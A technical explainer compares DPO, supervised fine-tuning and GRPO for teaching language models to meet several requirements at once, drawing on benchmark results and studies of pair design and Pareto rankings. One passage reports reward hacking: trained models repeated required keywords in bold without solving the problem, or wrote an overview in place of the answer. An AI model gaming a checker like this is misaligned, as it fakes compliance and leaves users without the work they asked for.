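Displacement is a plausible reason that two thirds of the sentences from Mahesh's DPO model contained no trait word. The chosen and rejected sentences both used trait words, so if training made both less probable, probability would shift to sentences without trait words, which were probably already the model's most common output. Squeezing also seems likely with Mahesh's pairs, because the model probably almost never wrote balanced sentences, and the published rejected answer, "ambitious and driven to create bold structures", is an unusual way to describe a worker.

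But strong displacement should have made trait-free sentences more common than before training, and Mahesh's three untrained models left out trait words even more often than the DPO model did. If LLaMA-3.1 8B started at a similar level, displacement alone cannot explain the result. The training also lasted only three passes, while Ren and Sutherland observed squeezing across eight.

Some of the lost probability may also have moved to synonyms, which Mahesh's scoring does not count, so measured compliance could fall even when a reader would consider the displacement harmless.

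Two measurements would distinguish these possibilities. The first is the average log-probability of the chosen and rejected sentences, recorded before training and at regular intervals during it, for both training and held-out occupations. The second is the share of trait-free outputs before and after training.

| Chosen sentences' log-probability | Share of trait-free outputs | Most likely explanation |
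|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Harmful displacement |
| Falls | Falls | Displacement towards other sentences with trait words |
| Rises slightly | Falls slightly | Too little training |

Log-probabilities for individual words would show where the change happened. One can add up the model's probabilities for the ten agentic and ten communal words after "The nurse was", and for just the communal words after "The nurse was confident and". Unlisted synonyms such as "kind" would need a separate total after the second prompt. If the communal total after "confident and" rose during training while the total after "The nurse was" fell, the model learned to complete a balanced description but became less likely to begin one.

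## How do DPO, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compare on instructions with several requirements?

A fair comparison would start every method from the same model, train SFT on the same compliant answers that DPO receives as its chosen answers, tune each method's settings separately, and count an output as a success only if it met every requirement. Mahesh's experiment clearly met only the first and last conditions. Researchers who train models to follow instructions have come closer, but none of the studies below meets all four.

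Their task also differs importantly from Mahesh's, because his prompts never mentioned the rule about traits and the model had to learn it from training. In instruction-following tests, the prompt states the requirements, which change from one prompt to the next. The model has to learn to follow whatever list it receives, and most models already do this some of the time before this training begins.

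### IFEval and IFBench

Most of these studies use IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of 541 prompts. Each prompt has one to three requirements, drawn from 25 types that a short program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every requirement. Instruction-level accuracy counts each requirement separately. Strict scoring checks the answer as written. Loose scoring also checks it after removing the first or last line and some formatting marks, so that an opening pleasantry does not cause a failure.

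Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that developers have overfitted their models to IFEval's 25 types of requirement. They built IFBench to test whether models can also follow new types. Its 300 prompts each contain one or two requirements, drawn from 58 types that IFEval lacks, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. When IFBench was released, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, while many models scored above 80% on IFEval.

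Both benchmarks are weak tests of whether a model can meet several requirements at once, because they include prompts with only one requirement. A model can raise its score on those prompts without getting better at meeting several requirements together.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 8B with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards from programs that check answers. Pyatkin and colleagues started from the version after DPO and applied a different round of reinforcement learning, aimed at instructions with checkable requirements. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column, measures general answer quality.

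| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Released model (SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| SFT, DPO, targeted reinforcement learning | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

The DPO stage added 8.3 points on IFEval and 4.8 on IFBench, so preference training after SFT is at least compatible with better compliance. The table doesn't show which method works best, because each stage used different data and built on the previous one. The targeted stage also trained on IFEval's 25 types of requirement, along with 29 new ones, so IFBench is the better measure of how well its training generalizes.

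### How GRPO works

The targeted stage used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and a program gives each answer a reward. Training then compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Each update raises the probability of an answer's tokens when its advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Developers usually limit how much one update can change the model, and many add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The updated model generates new answers, and the cycle repeats.

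In the nurse example, the reference model complies 1% of the time, so only 15% of groups of 16 answers contain a compliant one. Under an all-pass reward, if one answer in a group complies, its advantage is about +3.9 and that of each other answer is about −0.26. In groups with no compliant answer, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A pass-rate reward, which gives half a point for one trait, produces different rewards within 97% of groups. But in 82% of groups the best answer is only a partial success, so early training mostly encourages partial successes.

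Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward that gives partial credit, a weighted sum over the requirements met, and their model reached 92.2 on IFEval.

GRPO, like DPO, learns from relative differences between answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't convey an absolute standard either. Adding the same amount to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, and a group in which every answer passes produces the same zero signal as one in which every answer fails. GRPO's results are therefore hard to reconcile with the view that relative signals cannot teach a model to meet several requirements at once. Unlike DPO on fixed pairs, GRPO keeps scoring new answers, so once a new kind of failure appears in the groups, training makes it less likely.

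### DPO against GRPO on the same prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared DPO and GRPO in a controlled test. They wrote prompts with up to five requirements and collected answers from five models, including Llama 3.1 405B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of the answers met every requirement. They built preference pairs for 31,751 prompts, choosing an answer that met all the requirements over one that missed at least one. This is the two-tier ranking that expresses an AND. They then trained two versions of Tülu 3 8B, using either DPO on the pairs or GRPO on the same prompts.

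| Starting model | Method | IFEval (strict) | IFBench (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| After SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| After SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| After SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored higher in every comparison. On IFEval, which tests familiar types of requirement, it led by 8.9 and 10.0 points. These leads are too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, so they are strong evidence for GRPO. The evidence is weak on IFBench, which tests new types of requirement. GRPO led there by 3.4 and 1.3 points, and 1.3 points is about four of the 300 prompts.

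DPO on these pairs still seems to have helped the SFT model, which had scored 72.8 and 20.7. The model already trained with DPO gained about 4 points on IFBench and lost about 1 on IFEval. These changes are approximate because the scores in the table of stages are not labeled as strict or loose.

The test does not settle how well preference training can work. For each prompt, GRPO scored 16 new answers, while DPO had two fixed answers that other models had written. The pairs also included few examples of meeting many requirements at once. Of the cases in which a model met every requirement, 54% had only one requirement and 2% had five.

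The DPO runs used a single beta of 5, which is 50 times the default of 0.1. Under the standard loss, a pair's weight in the gradient would fall from 0.50 to below 0.01 by the time the margin reached 1, so training would almost stop after a small change. Some versions of DPO divide each log-probability by the answer's length, which would make a beta of 5 act like 0.025 for 200-token answers. The description of the test doesn't specify which version was used, and it reports no search over DPO settings.

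The choice of prompts may have mattered more than the choice of method on unfamiliar requirements. From the same starting model, GRPO scored 44.6 on IFBench in the full recipe but only 30.6 in the controlled test. A likely reason is that the controlled test could use only prompts that at least one of the five models had answered in full compliance. Reinforcement learning with a checker does not need a compliant answer in advance, so the full recipe could include harder prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues cite this as an advantage of reinforcement learning, though the two runs may have differed in other ways.

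The test did not include SFT, although the compliant answers could have served as training data. Other studies are more useful for comparing SFT with preference training.

### SFT and DPO on the same instructions

He, Zeng and colleagues (2024) come closest to a fair comparison in *From Complex to Simple*. They wrote 1,467 instructions, most with three to five requirements of the types used in IFEval. LLaMA2-13B-Chat answered each instruction, a script identified the requirements it had missed, and GPT-3.5-turbo revised the answer to meet them one at a time, producing a series of drafts that ended in a final answer. One group of models trained with SFT on the final answers. Another group trained on pairs that ranked the final answer above each earlier draft, using the DPO loss plus the SFT loss on the final answer. The table gives prompt-level accuracy on IFEval.

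| Model family | Before | SFT | DPO with an SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 28.8 | 38.8 | 42.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 29.9 | 46.2 | 48.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0 | 53.8 | 54.0 |

The pairs helped each time, but by only 22, 11 and 1 of the 541 prompts. Most of the improvement in the two LLaMA2 models came from the final answers alone.

Only 35% of those "positive" answers met every requirement, because GPT-3.5-turbo often failed to repair a draft or broke another requirement. He and colleagues repeated the test with LLaMA2-13B on the 515 instructions whose final answers met them all. SFT scored 44.6% and the combined loss 48.6%. This is the most informative result of its kind, because both methods trained on the same fully compliant answers. It suggests that the failed drafts contain information that SFT cannot use.

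He and colleagues trained no model on the DPO loss alone because they expected that to cause displacement. Their results therefore do not show that preference pairs can replace SFT.

They also wrote 200 harder prompts with six or seven requirements each, and neither SFT nor the combined loss came close to making the model meet all of them reliably. Full compliance rose from 1.0% before training to 5.0% with SFT and 7.5% with the combined loss. Both trained models met about half of the individual requirements.

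Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, tested DPO after SFT. They had a language model write instructions and programs to check whether answers followed them, then ran the programs to sort answers into passes and failures. They trained Qwen2-7B with SFT on the passes, then with DPO on either a fixed set of pairs or new pairs built from the model's own answers. The table gives loose prompt-level accuracy on IFEval, which was 43.6% before training.

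| Model that generated the data | SFT | SFT, then DPO on fixed pairs | SFT, then DPO on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4 | 52.9 | 59.3 | 59.5 |

With GPT-4's data, DPO raised the SFT score by more than 6 points. With Qwen2-72B's data, fixed pairs added almost nothing, perhaps because they were fewer (about 4,000 against 15,000) and lower in quality. Dong and colleagues report nearly 55% with one sixty-fourth of GPT-4's pairs, or about 230.

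The training data here barely covered meeting several requirements at once. Each hand-written seed instruction had a single requirement, and the rejected answers in the fixed pairs failed every checking program. The pairs taught the model to meet a requirement at all, which raised prompt-level accuracy. The improvement also depended on the benchmark. On FollowBench, where GPT-4 judges answers to prompts with up to five requirements, the average score with GPT-4's data was 55.1 after SFT, 54.4 after DPO on fixed pairs and 55.7 after DPO on new pairs.

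In *VCIFBench*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) worked at a scale closer to Mahesh's, training two models that answer questions about videos, Qwen3-VL-8B and MiniCPM-o-4.5, on 540 instructions with two preference pairs each. GPT-5.2 wrote the chosen answers, and the researchers revised them by hand. The rejected answer in one pair came from a model that had not seen the requirements, and the other was a copy of the chosen answer edited to break one requirement. DPO with LoRA, which Mahesh also used, raised the share of prompts whose answers met every requirement from 27.1% to 33.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 29.4% to 36.9% for MiniCPM-o-4.5.

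These prompts each had at least two requirements, so the result is direct evidence that training on about a thousand preference pairs can help a model meet several requirements at once. However, both models had already been tuned extensively, and without an SFT arm, it is unknown whether fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone would have raised compliance as much.

Other work supports the general pattern but gives less detail. *IOPO* (2024) compares SFT and DPO with a method that also trains on which of two instructions an answer fits. In its ablation, comparisons between answers contributed 2.1 points for Qwen2-7B and about 1.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The *Index SLM Technical Report* evaluates DPO after SFT on an in-house test of about 300 prompts in five categories. It reports only a modest gain in instruction following, with larger gains in writing and open-ended questions.

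### Where SFT does better, and where it does little

He and colleagues also tested their models on requirements unlike those in the training data, and the ranking changed. On CELLO, a benchmark of complex instructions in Chinese, SFT raised LLaMA2-13B's score from 40.2 to 56.1, while the combined loss raised it to 44.2. On FollowBench prompts that mix several kinds of requirement, SFT scored 38.8 and the combined loss 36.5, though the two were nearly equal over the whole benchmark. They suggest that DPO may generalise less well to prompts unlike its training pairs. If so, when the training data uses the same types of requirement as IFEval, a comparison on IFEval alone overstates how well DPO handles other requirements.

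Training on positive examples doesn't guarantee success, though. In a pilot study, He and colleagues fine-tuned two models on GPT-3.5-turbo answers that had passed a check of every requirement. Most of the instructions had more than three requirements. Compliance on IFEval rose from 26.9% to 28.9% for one model and from 25.8% to 26.1% for the other. Training on instructions that mostly had one requirement often made the models worse at instructions with several.

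Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, similarly found that GRPO worked better than SFT. SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 73.9 to 74.5 on IFEval, while GRPO raised it to 78.9. On CFBench, where they also scored full compliance, SFT lowered the model from 47 to 43 and GRPO raised it to 52. The pattern was the same for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

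Besides changing the loss, the GRPO recipe averaged the reward over requirements and trained on simpler versions of each instruction, with one requirement, then two, and so on up to five. Without these simpler versions, the distilled model scored 4 points lower on IFEval and received rewards less often during training. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

SFT reached 99.9% on Mahesh's task, which had one fixed rule. When every prompt has a different list of requirements, the model has no single pattern to copy, and SFT's advantage shrinks or disappears.

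### Reinforcement learning without example answers

Pyatkin and colleagues have evidence against Mahesh's conclusion that explicit positive examples are necessary, at least for reinforcement learning. They applied GRPO directly to base models, which had been through pre-training but not SFT or DPO, and let them write out reasoning before answering. Llama 3.1 8B reached 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 on IFBench for the Tülu model that had gone through SFT and DPO first. The extra reasoning may account for part of that difference.

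The base models' pre-training data almost certainly included many instructions and answers, so the models did not start from scratch. The reward also came from a program that checks each requirement, not from human preferences. But nobody trained these models to imitate a set of compliant answers.

This training reduced general quality. A base Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 87.8 on IFEval but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2. Even the Tülu model, whose general quality was good at the start, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt asked the model to solve a pricing problem about a flower shop, with several required keywords, highlighted sections and a minimum length. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over, without solving the problem.

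The checker did not test whether the answer solved the problem, so the answer scored well on the training measure. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which models trained to complete a checklist sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a general reward model. An answer that met at least some requirements earned a bonus if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. The model trained this way scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the original 33.5, but it scored 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench, and most of the gain on unfamiliar requirements disappeared.

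### IFBench scores in 2026

Scores on IFBench have risen quickly since its release. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give strict prompt-level scores only for open models of 100 to 122 billion parameters. They measured the first, fourth, seventh and eighth models in the table themselves and took the other scores from public sources.

| Model | IFBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | 76.9 | 95.4 |
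| Qwen3.5 | 76.1 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS | 69.0 | 88.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 68.6 | 91.3 |
| Solar-Open | 57.7 | 88.0 |
| Mistral | 48.0 | 84.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 33.6 | 83.0 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 29.3 | 79.5 |

Amazon trained Rufus-Air from the base model behind GLM-4.5-Air, without DPO. It started with supervised fine-tuning on 9 million examples, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning and code, after which the model scored 63.8 on IFBench. A further stage of reinforcement learning on instructions, with a language model as judge, raised the score to 77.8.

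So the model was already 30 points ahead of GLM-4.5-Air before the training stage devoted to following instructions. The published scores don't show how much of that lead came from SFT. Chang and colleagues think SFT builds most of the model's abilities and reinforcement learning then refines them, but they note that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full ablations.

### Why DPO might help after SFT but not alone

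In several of the measurements above, DPO raised compliance in models that had already been through SFT. Mahesh skipped SFT and measured under 5%. None of these studies ran DPO on the same pairs with and without first doing SFT on compliant answers, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

Part of the difference may arise because the same multiplication of the odds adds far fewer percentage points when the success rate starts near zero. The DPO stage of Tülu 3 multiplied the odds of success on IFEval by about 1.6, which raised the score from 72.8% to 81.1%. The same multiplier would take a model from 0.1% to 0.16%. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the multipliers were only about 1.3 and 1.4. If Mahesh's model started at 0.1%, its odds rose 47-fold, far more than in any of these successes. These figures are rough because benchmark scores average over prompts of very different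 difficulty. They still suggest that DPO alone looked like a failure mainly because the model started from such a low success rate, and that SFT helps by raising compliance to a level where a moderate change in odds visibly changes the score.

SFT can also make the training data more useful by raising compliance. If a model complies half the time, half of its sampled pairs contain one pass and one failure, compared with 2% if it complies 1% of the time. GRPO with an all-pass reward benefits in the same way, because the share of groups of 16 with at least one compliant answer rises from 15% at 1% compliance to 81% at 10%. Chang and colleagues apply this idea by dropping prompts that the model always solves and, in most stages, those it never solves.

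Third, SFT may reduce displacement by making the answers in the pairs more probable under the model. Ren and Sutherland's experiment, in which SFT on both answers improved the later DPO stage, supports this. So does a comparison in the *Index SLM Technical Report*. To train the model to refuse unsafe requests, its developers first considered using human-written refusals as the chosen answers. These were improbable under the SFT model, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Using refusals that the SFT model had written under a special system prompt avoided both problems.

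An experiment could separate these explanations by using SFT to bring copies of one model to 1%, 10% and 50% compliance, then running DPO on each copy with the same pairs. If the odds of compliance rose by a similar factor for each copy, the starting level would explain most of the difference. If the factor grew with the starting level, SFT would also be making DPO more effective.

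## Which comparisons should the training data contain?

The pairs in a preference dataset determine which mistaken rules a model can learn while still fitting all the data. In the nurse task, the four outcomes form six kinds of pair. The table shows how often each kind would appear if a developer sampled two sentences from the example's reference model.

| Pair | Share of random pairs | What training on it encourages | What it leaves open |
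|---|---|---|---|
| Both over neither | 1.6% | Using trait words | Whether one kind of trait word is enough |
| Both over A only | 0.2% | Adding a communal word to an agentic one | Whether a communal word alone is enough |
| Both over B only | 0.2% | Adding an agentic word to a communal one | Whether an agentic word alone is enough |
| A only over neither | 14.4% | Using an agentic word | That both sentences fail |
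| B only over neither | 16.0% | Using a communal word | That both sentences fail |
| A only against B only | 1.8% | Swapping one trait for the other | How to get both |

In the other 65.8% of draws, the two sentences have the same outcome. Only about one draw in 260 pairs a balanced sentence with a near miss (a sentence that fails just one requirement), so developers usually have to build such pairs.

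### Mistaken rules that fit the pairs

If every pair in a dataset ranks "both" over "neither", the loss contains no term for partial successes, so it never penalises them. A model could then fit every pair by learning the OR rule, which is to use a trait word of either kind.

The next table shows the results of this rule and others. In each row, training has multiplied the probability of the outcomes that fit the rule by about 403 relative to the rest. Every pair in the data therefore has a margin of 6, and all four models have the same DPO loss of 0.44 at β = 0.1.

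| Pairs in the data | Rule the model learns | Both | One trait | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both over neither | Use either kind of trait word | 5.0% | 94.1% | 1.0% |
| Both over A only | Use a communal word | 8.9% | 89.3% | 1.8% |
| Both over A only, both over B only | Use both kinds or neither | 1.2% | 0.1% | 98.7% |
| All three of these | Use both kinds | 80.3% | 3.8% | 15.9% |

More training could not raise compliance above 5% for the model that learned the OR rule, because only 5% of the reference model's sentences with a trait word are balanced. With all three kinds of pair, a wider margin does raise compliance, which reaches 99% at the margin of 9.19 calculated earlier.

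"Use both kinds or neither" would be an odd rule for a model to learn, but displacement could have a similar effect by moving probability from sentences with one trait to sentences with none. Pairs with "both" preferred over "neither" guard against this. Near-miss pairs rule out the OR rule, but their similar wording can contribute to displacement.

Dong and colleagues' fixed pairs had no near misses, while Xu and colleagues built one near miss for each instruction. Mahesh did not report the mix of pairs.

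Pairs that rank a partial success over "neither" can help even though they contain no compliant sentence. If the model learns to value each trait separately, a margin of 6 on both kinds of pair would raise compliance to 95%, because balanced sentences gain from both traits. If it learns only that some trait word is better than none, compliance again stops at 5%. These pairs are therefore useful when compliant answers are rare, but the training data also needs near-miss pairs to show that one trait is not enough.

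"A only" and "B only" both fail the constraint, so it gives no reason to rank one above the other. If raters like confident descriptions and always choose "A only", they train the model to replace communal words with agentic ones, which makes it less likely to include the communal word that the constraint requires.

### Pareto dominance and the three programs

A rule called Pareto dominance gives the five useful rankings and omits the harmful one. One answer dominates another if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. The rule leaves a pair unranked if each answer passes a check that the other fails, or if both pass exactly the same checks.

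With two requirements, dominance ranks five of the six pairs of different outcomes. With five requirements, there are 32 possible outcomes and 496 pairs, and dominance ranks only 211 of them. Ranking the other 285 requires deciding which requirements matter more.

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, illustrate this with three programs and three tests:

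| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | fail | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 | fail | fail | pass | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | pass | fail | fail | 0 | 1/3 |

Program 1 dominates program 3 because it passes the test that program 3 passes and one more. Program 2 is the only one that passes test 3, so dominance doesn't rank it against either of the others.

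The all-pass reward is zero for all three programs, so GRPO learns nothing from this group, even though program 1 is clearly better than program 3. It will learn nothing until the model happens to write a program that passes every test.

The pass-rate reward does produce a signal, but it ranks program 1 above program 2. In GRPO, program 1 gets an advantage of about +1.41, and programs 2 and 3 get about −0.71 each. Training therefore discourages program 2, the only one that passes test 3, as strongly as program 3, which passes no test that program 1 fails. Weighting the tests differently could prevent this, but someone would have to choose the weights.

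*MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of pass-rate rewards. Small differences in reward can produce large updates, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. If seven of eight answers meet four of five requirements and the eighth meets three, the eighth gets an advantage of about −2.65, the same as if it had met none.

### Training on a partial order

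Yamashita and colleagues propose Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), a training method that scores each answer with DPO's implicit reward and then uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings. In this model, a ranking is filled from the top down, and each remaining answer's probability of coming next is proportional to the exponential of its score.

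Three of the six possible rankings of the three programs put program 1 above program 3. POLPO adds up the probabilities of those three rankings and trains the model to increase the total. Program 2 can appear anywhere, so its score cancels, leaving

P(program 1 above program 3) = e^(s₁) / ( e^(s₁) + e^(s₃) )

where s₁ and s₃ are the two scores. This is the probability that DPO would use for the pair. Program 2 receives no direct push.

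POLPO and DPO differ when a group contains several comparisons. Suppose one answer passes everything and two others fail. If all three scores are equal, the chance that the passing answer comes first is 1/3. DPO treats the two comparisons as separate events with a probability of 1/2 each, which would give 1/4. POLPO treats the full set of comparisons as one event, which gives 1/3. The extra calculation added at most 0.12% to training update time in the main experiments.

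*Beyond Pairs*, by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), also trains on several answers at once, using a graph of which answers beat which. Programs that pass the same fraction of tests, but not the same tests, share a layer and are not compared. Every answer in a higher layer beats every answer in the layers below, so if the layers follow the pass rate, program 1 still beats program 2. Yamashita and colleagues tested this loss, GraphDPO, on Pareto comparisons instead.

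### FizzBuzz

To isolate the effect of the comparisons, Yamashita and colleagues used a toy version of FizzBuzz, a common programming exercise. The program must output "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and the input itself otherwise. They used a small table of probabilities instead of a language model to fill in the program's three branches, each with a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words. Each whole number from 1 to 60 was a separate check.

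This allows about 5.5 million programs, of which only two are correct, so a random draw succeeds about once in 2.8 million attempts. Each training run drew only 512,000 programs. The researchers tested three pairs of divisors, five runs each, and recorded when the probability of a fully correct program reached 90%.

POLPO reached it in every run, after about 96,000 to 100,000 programs on average. GRPO never reached it with the all-pass reward. With the pass-rate reward, GRPO reached it in three of five runs for the divisors 3 and 5, three of five for 3 and 7, and one of five for 3 and 11.

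A version of POLPO that ranked only fully correct programs above the rest also never reached 90%. This is equivalent to ranking "both" above everything else, so it had no pairs to learn from until a correct program appeared. When the researchers limited the divisors to 15 or less, correct programs appeared often enough for this version to succeed in every run, but it needed about 132,000 programs, compared with 82,000 when POLPO used all the Pareto comparisons. This suggests that comparisons between failing answers are essential when success is very rare, and that they still reduce the number of samples needed when success is less rare.

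For the divisors 3 and 11, a high average can also hide near-total failure on one check. The number 33 is the only multiple of both up to 60, so a program can get it wrong and still pass the other 59 checks. After 153,600 programs, GRPO with the pass-rate reward produced programs that passed 98.07% of the checks on average but had only a 0.03% chance of passing the check for 33. POLPO's chance of passing that check was 99.28%.

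The pass-rate reward can also discourage partial programs that would help fix this. For example, a program might handle 33 and the other multiples of 3 correctly but lack a branch for multiples of 11. It fails on 11, 22, 44 and 55 and passes 56 checks, so the pass-rate reward ranks it below the program that fails only on 33. Dominance ranks neither program above the other, so training can keep the branch for 33 until a program combines it with the other branches.

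### Results with language models

Yamashita and colleagues then trained small Qwen models on code and instructions. For each prompt, the model wrote 8 new answers, or 16 on two of the instruction datasets, and programs checked them. In one arm, they used DPO on every pair in which one new answer dominated another. This was online DPO, unlike Mahesh's runs, which used a fixed set of pairs.

MBPP and APPS are sets of programming problems. The IFM5 prompts each have one to five requirements and come from training data that Pyatkin and colleagues released. MulDimIF has instructions at four levels of difficulty. An answer succeeds on MathIF only if it solves a maths problem and meets every added requirement. The table gives the percentage of prompts with full success.

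| Training method | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B model | APPS | IFM5 | MulDimIF | MathIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 57.3 | 6.2 |
| GRPO, all-pass reward | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 56.4 | 88.3 | 22.6 |
| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 | 57.1 | 89.1 | 30.7 |
| DPO on Pareto pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 61.0 | 89.0 | 31.9 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 61.3 | 90.1 | 33.8 |

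The IFM5 result is hard to reconcile with Mahesh's claim that pairwise preferences cannot teach a conjunction. DPO raised full compliance from 27.1% to 61.0%, about 4 points above the better GRPO run and within noise of POLPO. On prompts with exactly five requirements, compliance rose from 3.7% to 25.2%, compared with about 20% for either GRPO reward. The model still failed on three quarters of these prompts, so its compliance was far from reliable. The test prompts came from the same data as the training prompts, so the result doesn't show how well DPO handles new kinds of requirement.

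In Pyatkin and colleagues' controlled test, by contrast, GRPO beat DPO, which used fixed pairs from other models and a beta of 5. In the pairwise training described here, the model wrote its own answers throughout, and beta was 0.001. With that beta, a pair keeps more than half its initial weight in the gradient even at a margin of 900. Either difference could explain the better result, and no experiment has tested them separately.

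DPO did worse on code. For the smaller model on MBPP, it trailed GRPO with either reward by about 2 to 3 points, and on APPS by about 2, though APPS had only one run per method. After training on a third coding dataset, AceCode, DPO scored 75.6% on HumanEval, against 78.0% for POLPO and for GRPO with the all-pass reward. DPO also trailed GRPO with the pass-rate reward at the hardest level of MulDimIF, 83.4% to 85.6%. GraphDPO had the highest score at that level, 86.2%, but trailed POLPO overall on all of these datasets.

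MathIF shows why developers should measure how often answers are correct and also meet every requirement. With the model's separate reasoning step turned off, GRPO with the all-pass reward solved the most maths problems, 31.4% against POLPO's 26.9%, but POLPO had more answers that did both, 21.4% against 20.2%. That gap is only about five of the 420 prompts, so it illustrates how the two measures differ but is weak evidence that POLPO is better.

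### How much did the Pareto comparisons matter?

Partial successes made many more groups useful. An all-pass reward needs groups that contain both a fully compliant answer and a failing one, and only 17.7% of groups did at the start of training on IFM5. But 47.7% contained a Pareto comparison. The same share contained answers with different pass rates, so the Pareto rule did not provide more groups to learn from than the pass-rate reward.

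The two also usually gave the same order. Yamashita and colleagues found that only 8.9% of the initial IFM5 groups contained both answers that dominance could rank and answers that passed different checks and that it could not rank. On MBPP, such groups never exceeded about 7% for the smaller model or 2% for the larger one. Most of the gap between GRPO and the preference methods on IFM5 therefore probably comes from the loss functions or their settings, rather than from avoiding trade-offs between requirements.

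A version of POLPO that ranked answers by pass rate gives a closer test. With the smaller model, it scored 42.0% on MBPP, compared with 44.7% for the Pareto version. With the larger model, it scored 67.4%, compared with 67.9%. Three runs per method are too few to establish a half-point difference when one method's results vary by about two points. The case for using dominance rather than pass rates is strong in FizzBuzz, which has 60 checks, but much weaker on problems with three checks.

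The researchers also tried POLPO with only the strict comparisons, which rank answers that passed every test above all others. This version scored 39.9% with the smaller model and 66.4% with the larger one. These results support including comparisons between failing answers, but some of the gap could come from the strict version's lower learning rate, which the researchers had selected for GRPO.

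### When the preferred answer breaks another rule

Building Pareto pairs means checking the answers against every requirement. Developers often have human preferences for one quality and a separate score for another. In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) call a pair a conflict pair if the chosen answer does worse on the separate score, and a matching pair otherwise. Raters chose the longer answer in 57% of the pairs that Liu and Yan used from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. Those are conflict pairs if the developer wants short answers.

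Preference pairs can train a model to break a hard constraint, such as correctness in maths. Liu and Yan built pairs from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and marked the answer with the more detailed explanation as chosen. In 71% of pairs, the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. If a developer wants answers that are both detailed and correct, such a pair is like "A only" over "B only", where A is detail and B is correctness, and DPO trains the model to give up correctness for detail.

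Liu and Yan call the resulting rise in average cost "constraint drift", where the cost might be an answer's length or whether it is wrong. Conflict pairs tend to raise the cost and matching pairs tend to lower it. Before training, a developer can compare the two effects with this ratio:

ratio = (share of matching pairs × their average cost gap) / (share of conflict pairs × their average cost gap)

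A cost gap is the size of the difference in cost between the two answers in a pair. The ratio is below 1 exactly when the chosen answers cost more on average than the rejected ones. In that case, conflict pairs dominate and the developer should intervene. If 60% of pairs conflict and all the gaps are equal, the ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If the average gap is instead 4 on matching pairs and 2 on conflicting ones, the ratio is (0.4 × 4)/(0.6 × 2), or 1.33, and the developer should not need to intervene even though most pairs conflict.

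### What the ratio assumes

A pair's effect on the model's expected cost is the product of its weight in the gradient, its cost gap and a third factor, the change in expected cost per unit of gap when the model learns that pair. Every margin is zero at the start, so the weights are equal and cancel when conflict pairs are compared with matching pairs. Liu and Yan assume that each update is small and that the third factor is positive and about the same for both kinds of pair, so it cancels too.

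Training on a pair can move probability to answers outside the pair, which the ratio doesn't account for. This displacement could break the assumption about the third factor. The balance also changes as the margins grow. When Liu and Yan updated the weights but kept the other assumptions, the ratio on HelpSteer2 fell from 0.71 to 0.60 during training.

To test the ratio, they trained models with different average weights on the conflict pairs, from 0, which removes those pairs, to 1, which is plain DPO. The ratio should equal the average weight at which drift disappears.

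| Dataset | Conflict pairs | Ratio | Weight at which drift disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (length) | 57% | 0.71 | about 0.76 |
| GSM8K (correctness) | 71% | 0.40 | about 0.27 |
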